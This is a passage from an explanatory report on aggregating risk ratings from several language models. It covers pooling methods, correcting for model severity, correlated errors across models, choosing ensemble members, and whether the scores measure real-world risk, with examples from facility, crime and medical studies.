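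This finding is compatible with JudgeMoE's trouble with a weak model, because Li combined votes, each with a limited weight, and recalibrated the result using half the data. In a logarithmic pool of distributions, one model's near-zero probability can pull the combined probability close to zero. Without recalibration, dropping weak models sometimes helped in Li's tests too. An analyst with few known outcomes is probably better off with a small panel of decent models and equal weights.

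The logarithmic pool automatically gives more weight to whichever model is more confident about a facility. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) warn in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that such weights are unreliable when models are miscalibrated. In their alternative, each model learns to place a bet on every question, and the bet becomes its weight. The payout has a term that grows with the square of the bet, so the most profitable bet is proportional to how far the model's expected score exceeds the others'. On question-answering and forecasting tests, this method performed as well as methods that learn the weights centrally, but the models still need many questions with known answers to learn from.

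### Models with low answer mass

Rescaling hides a model's answer mass, the total probability it put on valid answers. Suppose model A has a rescaled probability of 0.20 for "high" and an answer mass of 0.95, while model B has a rescaled probability of 0.90 and an answer mass of 0.10. A linear pool with equal weights gives 0.55, and 0.45 of that comes from B, even though B was unlikely to give a valid answer.

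The analyst could instead average the token probabilities before rescaling. This is the same as weighting each model by its answer mass:

(0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.27

The method has no effect on a logarithmic pool, where each model's answer mass multiplies every answer by the same factor and cancels out.

Weighting by answer mass is reasonable only if low mass means that a model's rating is less reliable, but often it just means that the model was going to begin with a preamble. If B tends to refuse alarming descriptions, weighting also reduces its influence on the ratings of facilities where its judgement might matter most. It is better to change B's prompt, and to exclude B's rating if the answer mass stays low.

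Excluding ratings makes averages less comparable when some models rate higher than others. Suppose model A usually rates facilities one point higher than model B. They give one facility a 4 and a 3, for an average of 3.5. A second facility is just as dangerous, but A refuses to rate it, so its average is B's rating of 3 and it looks safer than the first.

### Correcting for severity

If every model rates every facility, a constant difference in severity doesn't affect the ranking by average rating. When ratings are missing, or when the absolute level matters, the analyst has to estimate each model's severity and remove it. The standard tool comes from educational testing, where some examiners mark more harshly than others, and takes its name from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. For facilities, the Rasch model looks like this:

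log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = danger of the facility − reluctance of the model − threshold for rating k

The left side of the equation compares two neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 3. Suppose a facility has a danger of 1.0 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. The result is 0.5 for a model with a reluctance of zero, so a 4 is more probable than a 3. For a model with a reluctance of 1.0, the result is −0.5, so a 3 is more probable. The two models give different ratings, but the facility's fitted danger is the same. The fitted danger replaces the average rating and remains comparable when some ratings are missing.

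Researchers usually fit the equation to printed ratings, but an analyst with token probabilities can compute the left side directly from each answer distribution. For a yes-or-no question, the correction adds a constant to each model's log-odds. This doesn't fix overconfidence, which requires multiplying the log-odds, so the analyst should correct overconfidence first.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the method to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. More than 200 people had already rated each comment, so Sachdeva and Boudol could place the models on the same scale as the human raters. All nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than the median person, so averaging their ratings would not have removed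 the difference. In a larger set of 33 models, capability and reluctance to give hateful ratings had a correlation of 0.52.

Reluctance also changed with the prompt. Reversing the order of the ten questions made most models more reluctant, and the change was statistically significant for four of the nine. GPT-OSS 120B changed the most, with its odds of moving up a category falling by almost half. An analyst therefore needs to estimate reluctance separately for each prompt as well as for each model.

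Even with a fixed prompt, one severity estimate per model was not enough, because severity varied with the question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Their ratings also varied with the group that a comment targeted. If a model overrates the risk of chemical plants and underrates that of warehouses, subtracting its average severity will leave the plants' ratings too high and the warehouses' too low. The analyst can estimate severity separately for each type of facility, but each estimate then rests on fewer ratings.

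## What agreement between models shows

Suppose ten models rate a facility, and their expected ratings run from 2.3 to 3.3 with an average of 2.8. The spread shows only how much the models differ from one another. They could all be wrong in the same direction, so an analyst who treated the spread as a margin of error and published 2.8 ± 0.2 could understate the error.

### Correlated errors and shared bias

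A model's error is its rating minus the correct one. Suppose that M models are equally noisy, so that across many facilities each model's errors have a variance of s², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then:

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/M)

If the models' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging ten models cuts the variance to a tenth of one model's. If their correlation r is 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of one model's. Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance stays above 0.6 of one model's however many are averaged.

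Suppose ten models rate a facility, each model's error has a standard deviation s of 0.5 points, and the errors of any two models have a correlation r of 0.6. The ratings differ only by the part of the errors that the models don't share, which has a variance of s²(1 − r), so their standard deviation is typically about 0.32. Dividing this by √10, which assumes independent errors, gives a standard error of 0.10, but the average's true typical error is 0.40. If r rises to 0.9, the calculated standard error falls to 0.05 while the true typical error rises to 0.48. The average can therefore be less accurate when the models agree more closely.

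Researchers often convert r into an effective number of independent models, M / (1 + (M − 1)r), where M is the actual number of models. Ten models with r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

The formula leaves out bias. If every model rates facilities 0.7 points too high, the average is also 0.7 points too high, no matter how many models there are. A constant bias changes neither the correlation nor the spread, so the analyst can find it only by comparing the ratings with known outcomes.

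### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. The rate was 42% on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%, respectively, but that baseline is easy to beat because some wrong options seem plausible to almost anyone. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

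In a third test, which was closer to risk rating, twenty models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, because each mistake shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

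In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers and measured the errors in powers of ten. For the median model, 91% of the variance came from its average error on each question, which repeating the question can't remove. Averaging 30 answers from one model cut the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased and independent, averaging would have cut it by 74% to 79%.

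Different models also made similar errors. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, which means the models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. Every model's average error was positive, so averaging all 15 did not reduce the bias.

In another part of the experiment, teams of five copies of one model read one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds, the typical spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error the copies shared had barely changed. Someone who used the spread as a margin of error would have thought the estimates about 15 times as precise as before. The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest models.

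In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

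Manrique and colleagues also found that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and concluded that the models collectively know the answers. That figure is weak evidence for this, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Even when models agree unanimously, their answers can be less reliable than the agreement suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%.

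Two other studies calculated effective numbers for models that act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
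| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number measures how much averaging helps, not how accurate the panel is. The three frontier models in the table were each right about 92% of the time, while the open models averaged 63%.

Error correlations are harder to interpret when outcomes involve chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an error correlation of 0.77. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening, and two models' forecasts differ from 0.5 by independent amounts of about 0.1. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96, although the models made no mistakes in common.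 The bias that the paper found is more informative. All three models gave "Yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

### 241 models on existential risk

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. AI researchers had answered the same question in an earlier survey. The models' answers are stated probabilities, not token probabilities.

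| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

If the models were independent and unbiased, the standard error of their mean would be 4.6/√241, or 0.3 percentage points, and the risk would almost certainly lie between 9% and 11%. Kauk does not claim this precision and considers the models' position unlikely to be an independent judgement. Nobody can measure how biased the models are on this question, or how correlated their errors are, because there are no past outcomes to compare with their answers. Ensembles that forecast other unprecedented catastrophes have the same problem.

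The models' answers vary less than the researchers' partly because each model's figure is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

The mean also depends on which models are in the sample. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, so a sample with fewer cheap models would have had a higher mean. Newer models' estimates were closer together, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5 for older models, but their upper limits for the risk were higher, so the closer agreement did not reflect greater certainty.

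### Why models agree

Models might agree because they know the same facts, because they learned from the same text, or because developers trained them in similar ways.

Shared knowledge is the most reassuring explanation for agreement between models. If ten models have all learned that a corroded chlorine valve is dangerous, their agreement reflects a fact about valves. Shared knowledge doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong answers, though missing the same facts could. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law, for example, depended on a document that the prompt didn't include or on a ruling too recent for the training data. Difficulty in general explains little. On the main data set, Kohli found that how much people disagreed about each item accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

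The rest of the agreement could plausibly come from shared text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many leading models may draw on overlapping collections of web pages, such as those derived from Common Crawl. In the existential-risk study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so some models may have been repeating published estimates.

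*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested the effect of pretraining directly. The researchers trained a base model on about 1,000 instructions, including 30 metaphors that avoided the topics and images they planned to test. The model still favoured particular images, such as a river for time, which it must have picked up in pretraining. Adding a single example of the favoured image to the training data made that image much more common. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had almost no effect, and such unlikely images took hold only after five to seven copies. This suggests that instruction training mostly amplifies preferences created in pretraining, at least for metaphors.

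The evidence is mixed on whether shared training makes models share errors. Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open models to judge responses, and the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. They trained only small add-ons to the models, so the much longer training that frontier models receive could still have an effect. In *SynthAVE*, models from the same company shared more errors (0.53 within model families, 0.34 across them), but in Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies were as alike in their errors as three Gemini models.

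Shared training text is the best-supported explanation for the agreement between models, but none of these studies isolates the cause for risk ratings. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether it still gives similar answers, which would come closer to isolating the cause.

### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreement often points to a fault in the question. If some models rate a facility 2 and others 4, the ratings may be for different periods or site boundaries, which the analyst can specify before asking again. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) found, on three sets of yes-or-no questions, that asking one model several framings of a question and taking a vote of its answers was more accurate than taking a vote of several models on one framing. An analyst should therefore vary the wording as well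 as the model. If all the models receive the same badly worded prompt, they may all make the same error, which won't show up as disagreement.

By comparing models across many facilities, an analyst can separate differences in severity, which can be corrected, from differences in judgement. If two models rank the facilities differently, there is a difference in judgement.

Disagreement between models can also expose a confident mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least from run to run. In these cases, other models disagreed with it more when it was wrong than when it was right. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also looks for confident mistakes, but measures disagreement by how low a probability a second model assigns to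 the tokens of the first model's answer. Neither method needs cases with known answers, so the analyst could use either to choose which ratings to check by hand.

Comparing models' answers does not reveal mistakes that all the models make. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If a facility's description omits that the chlorine tank is full, ten models can agree on a low risk rating, and the analyst would have no reason to look again.

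### Choosing the members of an ensemble

Defenders of ensembles reply that correlated errors are a reason to choose models more carefully, not to rely on one. Krüger's result for the linear pool guarantees an improvement only on the members' average score. Beating the best member is harder. Suppose model A is the more accurate of two unbiased models. An equal average of A and B is better than A alone only if B's typical error is small enough compared with A's:

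| Error correlation | Largest typical error for B, relative to A's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times |
| 0.6 | 1.23 times |
| 0.9 | 1.05 times |

A fairly weak model can therefore help if its errors are independent of A's, but a near-copy of A helps only if it is almost as accurate as A.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, scored every permitted way of dividing a team of five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four models. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy alone, but excluding it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar to each other. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same questions and give no confidence intervals, so the size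 of the benefit is uncertain.

Choosing models for diversity alone can produce a less accurate ensemble than choosing the most accurate models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, selected ensembles from 12 models for yes-or-no medical questions, using 80% of the data to choose and the rest to test. Picking the five most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0%. Their method, which adds whichever model contributes the most new information about the correct answer, reduced this to 16.3%. A method that penalised similar answers added weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

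The Fermi study found similar limits. Mixing the five models closest in accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used one of those models. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. The models in Aitchison and colleagues' pool were much closer in accuracy, which may be why diversity mattered more there.

Learned weights can also take advantage of differences between models' errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined forecasts from 15 models and tested the combinations on 94 questions resolved after the models' training data ended. Weights learned from earlier questions gave a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for a plain average. The weights correlated with the independence of a model's errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy. However, answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which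 is better than the plain average and only slightly worse than the learned combination.

All these selection methods need cases with known answers, which are scarce for accidents. Expert ratings are easier to collect, but they would only show which models deviate from those ratings in different ways. If the experts share a mistake about chemical plants, a model that repeats it will look accurate, and the selection will favour it over a model that judges the plants correctly.

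## Whether the ratings measure real-world risk

An analyst who rates a facility 4 may mean only that it is more dangerous than the facilities rated 3. A reader may take the score as a probability of an accident, and an inspector may use it to decide which sites to visit. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | What it means for facilities | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score ranks cases by risk | Higher-scored facilities have more accidents | Outcomes for facilities across the range of scores, and a check that the ranking doesn't follow something other than risk |
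| The score is a probability of harm | Of facilities scored 0.05, about 5% have an accident within five years | A defined event and period, and enough outcomes to compare scores with frequencies |
| The score can set a decision threshold | Inspecting every facility above 0.05 has the lowest total cost | Accurate probabilities near the threshold, or a cut-off that worked on past cases, and the cost of each kind of error |

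Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others. The census scores, for example, ranked people well by income but were far from the true frequencies.

### What a single rating can mix together

A prompt that asks only for "risk" doesn't specify what the model should rate. Suppose that over five years, a chlorine storage site has a 0.1% chance of a leak that would kill 50 people, and a busy warehouse has a 20% chance of an accident that would break someone's leg. A model could rate both 4, the storage site for its severity and the warehouse for its likelihood. An inspector should start with the warehouse to prevent accidents but with the storage site to prevent deaths, and the equal ratings don't show this difference.

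Dread may also raise a rating. Psychologists use the word for the fear of harms that people can't control or that kill many at once. Text about chlorine probably expresses more dread than text about forklifts, so a model trained on such text could rate chlorine stores higher than their accident record justifies.

A score from token probabilities can also reflect the model's uncertainty. Suppose that, with full descriptions, a model puts all its probability on 1 for a safe site and on 5 for a dangerous one. With vaguer descriptions, it keeps half of its probability on the original rating and spreads the other half evenly over all five ratings. The safe site's expected rating rises from 1 to 2 and the dangerous site's falls from 5 to 4, although neither site has changed. Measuring uncertainty can still be useful. In the medical exam test by Bentegeac and colleagues, token probabilities helped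 to predict whether the model had chosen the right answer, which is different from measuring how much danger the patient was in.

An analyst can test whether a likelihood score also includes severity by changing one fact at a time. If the description gives the chance of a leak as 1%, the likelihood score should stay the same when the number of people living nearby goes from 10 to 10,000. If the score rises, it includes severity. The simplest remedy is to ask about likelihood and severity separately.

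The analyst's question names no event, population or period, so there is no frequency to compare the ratings with, even if they measure only likelihood. If a facility is rated 3.4 and a small fire injures one worker there three years later, nobody can say whether the fire counts for or against the rating. The analyst can still test whether higher-rated facilities have more fires, but only after choosing fires as the measure.

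### Neighbourhood names and crime

Nguyen and Lin used token probabilities to calculate expected safety ratings for 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles, then compared the ratings with police records of violent crime and with census data. Some prompts named the neighbourhood, some gave only its latitude and longitude, and some gave both.

When the prompt gave a neighbourhood's name, models generally rated neighbourhoods with more violent crime as less safe, which the table shows as a negative correlation. The last column shows how much lower, on a scale from 1 to 10, the models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood in 28 pairs of Los Angeles neighbourhoods with nearly equal crime rates. In each pair, one neighbourhood was at least 50% Hispanic and the other at most 25%.

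| Model | Correlation with crime, Chicago | Correlation with crime, Los Angeles | Lower rating in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.58 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.38 | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.51 | −0.38 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.65 | −0.57 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | −0.73 | 1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.78 | −0.70 | 2.30 |

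GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 ranked neighbourhoods best and also had the largest gaps. Someone who tested only the ranking would have chosen one of them without noticing the problem. Their gaps are larger partly because their ratings vary more overall, but every model had a gap clearly above zero.

The pairs didn't match on income, but a regression that controlled for both crime and income also showed a penalty in all seven models. GPT-4o mini's rating was 1.14 points lower for a neighbourhood that was 78% Hispanic than for one that was 11% Hispanic with the same crime rate and income. The data from Chicago can't show whether Black neighbourhoods face a similar penalty, because the share of Black residents and the crime rate are too closely correlated there (0.75).

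One objection is that police records partly reflect where officers patrol, so the models might be right and the records wrong. Nguyen and Lin compared homicides, which are nearly always reported, with offences whose recorded numbers depend on police activity, such as drug possession and trespassing. In Chicago, lower safety ratings went with more homicides, and the other offences explained almost nothing further. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the rates of the two kinds of offence are hard to separate in Chicago and the Los Angeles data leave out drug offences.

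The crime rate is also an imperfect measure of how safe it is to walk alone at night, which is what the prompt asked. It counts violent crimes per 1,000 residents at any hour, and in Los Angeles it includes violence between partners. A district with many visitors and few residents will have a high rate even if each visitor is fairly safe. The study is therefore evidence only about how well the ratings rank districts by a related measure. It can't test the probability claim, because no rating on the scale corresponds to a number of attacks per thousand walks.

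Removing the neighbourhood names doesn't solve the problem, because the names carried both the information about crime and the bias. In Chicago, six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating everywhere when they had only coordinates, with a standard deviation below 0.13 points. When Nguyen and Lin asked GPT-4o mini about Chicago neighbourhoods as if they were in Los Angeles, and the reverse, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the originals. Adding each neighbourhood's true crime ranking to the prompt reduced the link between the name's effect and the share of Black residents in Chicago, but not the link with the share of Hispanic residents in Los Angeles.

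A facility's name or town could have the same effect. The analyst can check by keeping the technical description fixed and changing only the address. If the rating moves by a point, the analyst needs to find out whether the change reflects something that affects the danger, such as the distance to a fire station, or only the neighbourhood's reputation.

### Probabilities for patients

In medicine, a patient's pretest probability is the chance that she has a disease before the doctor sees a test result, and it affects what the result means. If a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a positive result raises a pretest probability of 10% to 50%, and one of 40% to 86%. A model that overstates the pretest probability can therefore make a doctor far too confident that a patient who tests positive has the disease.

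Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, argue that next-word probability is not pretest probability. They tested two models that are now old, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, on three diagnosis tasks using structured health records. They tried three methods of extracting a probability and found that the models had limited ability to estimate pretest probabilities. Wagner and Abend's coin argument gives a more general reason for the same conclusion, since a model that always names the more likely diagnosis can be accurate while its token probabilities are far too high.

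The wording of a prompt can also prevent a rating from being a probability. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) asked four models to score the risk that psychiatric patients would need hospital treatment. The scores came from the models' printed answers, not from token probabilities. All four versions of the prompt told the models to leave out baseline risk. The probability that a patient will need hospital treatment has to include baseline risk, so a score that follows this instruction measures something else, perhaps how much the patient's features add to an average person's risk.

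Panda and colleagues tested reliability, which doesn't require outcome data. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 relevant facts such as diagnosis, sleep and a depression score. They then added facts with little or no medical relevance, five at a time up to 50, including eye colour, pet preference and whether the patient liked chocolate. They ran every combination of patient, prompt and model five times and measured how far the average score moved from the score based on the relevant facts alone.

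The study's summary reports a significant effect across all models and prompts, but the detailed results are less consistent. As irrelevant facts accumulated, scores moved further under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B and two for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, most prompts produced no clear trend. One of Claude's two results (p = 0.012) does not meet the stricter threshold of about 0.004 that Panda and colleagues set to account for running many tests.

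If adding an irrelevant detail, such as a patient's taste in chocolate, changes her risk score, the score can't accurately measure small differences in risk between patients. An analyst comparing facilities can easily test for this by adding the colour of the fence to each facility's description, and should then ignore any difference between facilities that is smaller than the resulting changes in score. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because a model that gave every case the same score would also pass.

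### HIGH, LOW and the cost of a mistake

For the threshold claim, Liu and colleagues provide the most direct test, and they used token probabilities. They gave four open models the records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years, and compared the probabilities of HIGH and LOW. When the prompt didn't mention the costs of errors, the models classified patients as follows:

| Model | HIGH among patients who developed diabetes | HIGH among the others |
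|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 53% |

All four models missed few cases but raised many false alarms. That trade-off could be sensible if a HIGH rating leads to a cheap blood test, but terrible if it leads to a drug with serious side effects. Nobody chose the trade-off, and someone who sees only the word HIGH can't tell what it is. Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluations report it.

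They then stated in the prompt how bad each kind of error was. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for HIGH should be a 33% chance of diabetes, and if it is 20 times as bad, about 5%. Changing a miss from twice as bad to 20 times as bad should therefore make HIGH more probable. Making the same change for a false alarm should make HIGH less probable, because the threshold rises from 67% to 95%.

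Liu and colleagues tested this by giving each of the four models the same costs in three different wordings. The score moved in the right direction for both kinds of error in only two of the 12 combinations, which were the two larger models with the original wording. Both models failed with the other two wordings. In eight of the 12 combinations, a larger number in the prompt mostly moved the score the same way, whichever error it described.

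Even the changes in the expected direction may have been too small. Going from 2 to 20 changes the odds at the threshold by a factor of ten. If the log-odds of HIGH measured how far a patient's risk was above the threshold, they should change by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, in each direction. For Llama 3.1 70B, they rose by 0.71 when misses became more serious and fell by 0.24 when false alarms did. Liu and colleagues tested only the direction and order of the changes, so this comparison rests on that assumption about the log-odds.

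The models' hidden layers contained more information than these decisions reflected. A probe of the activations separated patients who developed diabetes from those who didn't with an AUC of about 0.83, similar to that of conventional statistical models. That figure doesn't apply to the HIGH and LOW probabilities, which are what a user would see.

These were fairly small models answering without reasoning, and stronger models may handle costs better. Even so, the analyst has little to gain from putting the costs in the prompt. It is safer to ask only for the probability of an accident, correct it using past cases, and compare it with a threshold calculated separately. If the costs change, the analyst can move the threshold without running the model again.

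*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) proposes a check for models that make decisions. The model gives both a probability and an action, such as diagnosing a condition or abstaining, and the check tests whether any rational agent could hold those beliefs and act that way. Suppose a model gives a 3% chance of an accident at one facility and recommends inspecting it, but gives a 6% chance at another and advises against inspecting it, although the costs are the same. No single risk threshold fits both decisions, so either the model is not acting on its stated probabilities or its decisions are inconsistent. Passing the test does not show that the probabilities are accurate, because a model could pass even if all of them were ten times too high.

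### Estimating harms that have never happened

Some of the most important risks have no recorded outcomes to check estimates against. A facility may never have had a major leak, and nobody can run it a thousand times to see how often one happens. Risk analysts usually turn to experts in such cases, often with the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. The experts estimate the risk separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and revise their estimates.

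Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with language models that played different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and stated their estimates in writing. Lorenz and Fritz argue that a reliable estimator must be accurate on similar questions with known answers and must respond properly to relevant evidence. They count agreement with experts and sensible reasoning only as additional support, because experts can be wrong.

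To check the models' estimates against known answers, the researchers used the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one agent's result, showed the models the other agents' results, and asked for an estimate of the hidden one. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other agents' results as the estimate gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. Three open models did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, except that Llama 4 Maverick had a correlation of only 0.74 on one set of tasks. Each estimate came from a single round, so these results don't show whether revising the estimates improves them.

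To test the response to evidence, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmarks. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym, a larger set. The correlation can turn negative because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining ones, so a model that guesses near that average will guess lowest when the hidden score is highest.

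Most of the improvement came from the agents' names. A name is useful evidence if the model has learned how capable the agent is, but it would be a shortcut if the model had memorised the published results. CyberGym came out after both frontier models' training data ended, so they are unlikely to have memorised its results. The neighbourhood ratings also depended on names, which introduced a bias. When a score responds to a piece of evidence, an analyst still has to check that it responds by the right amount and for the right reason.

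The larger problem is that the proxy task is easier than estimating real-world risk. Estimating one agent's success rate is fairly easy with about 20 similar agents for comparison, but there is no such comparison group for estimating the chance that criminals will succeed in attacking a particular hospital. Even on the easier task, the models' ranges were too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

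Small leaks and failed safety inspections at the facility could serve as proxies for a major accident. They happen often enough to check the ratings against, but their causes may differ from those of a major accident. For example, a site with few slips and falls can still have poorly maintained chlorine valves.

Another approach is to break the accident into steps. Suppose a major release requires a valve to fail within five years (2%), the alarm to fail when that happens (10%), and the wind to be blowing towards houses (30%). The chance of all three is:

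0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0006, or 0.06%

The analyst can check each number against maintenance and weather records, even though the full accident has never happened. The probabilities must be conditional, so the alarm's 10% applies to cases where the valve has already failed. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three numbers is double its true value, the result is eight times too high.

### What agreement with experts can prove

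Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat studies in which human experts had estimated cyber risks. In one, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that attackers would develop malware with help from an AI model that could solve a given hacking task. Harder tasks imply a more capable model, so the estimates should rise with difficulty. Both the experts' and the language models' estimates rose, from about 27–34% for the easiest task to 38–82% for the hardest.

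GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of two human panels by an average of 5 percentage points, but the panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. The panels can't both have been close to the truth, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence that GPT-5.1's estimates are accurate. It does suggest that an organisation could use GPT-5.1 in place of that panel when it can't afford to hire one.

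In a study of ransomware by Barrett and colleagues (2025), the models came close to the experts' probabilities but diverged on counts, such as the number of attackers, and gave much lower figures for the ransom. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000 from those who did. Most of the simulated experts started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. The question was meant to cover only attacks in which the victim paid, but its wording was ambiguous. Lorenz and Fritz traced the low ransom figures to this ambiguity by reading the models' rationales and reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median.

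Experts and models can also disagree without either being shown to be wrong. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) had five models and 50 professionals rate the security of an invented supplier from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). The models' scores were the ratings they wrote out, averaged over five runs. The 18 questions covered subjects such as backups, software inventories and staff training, and the answers were mostly reassuring.

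The models' average rating was 1.94, and the professionals' was 3.60. The two groups ranked the 18 items similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. Both rated the supplier's software inventory, which was only 85% complete, as the greatest concern. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models systematically underestimate risk.

The study can't show whether the ratings match real-world risk, because the supplier is fictional and will never have a security breach. The scale also doesn't define the event being rated, so one person could give a 2 and another a 4 even if both thought a breach was equally likely. The professionals may have been too cautious, or the models may have given too much weight to the supplier's description of itself. Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security, and individual ratings varied widely, with a typical standard deviation of 2.44 points. ChatGPT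 5's average rating of 2.92 was not significantly different from the less experienced participants' average of 3.12.

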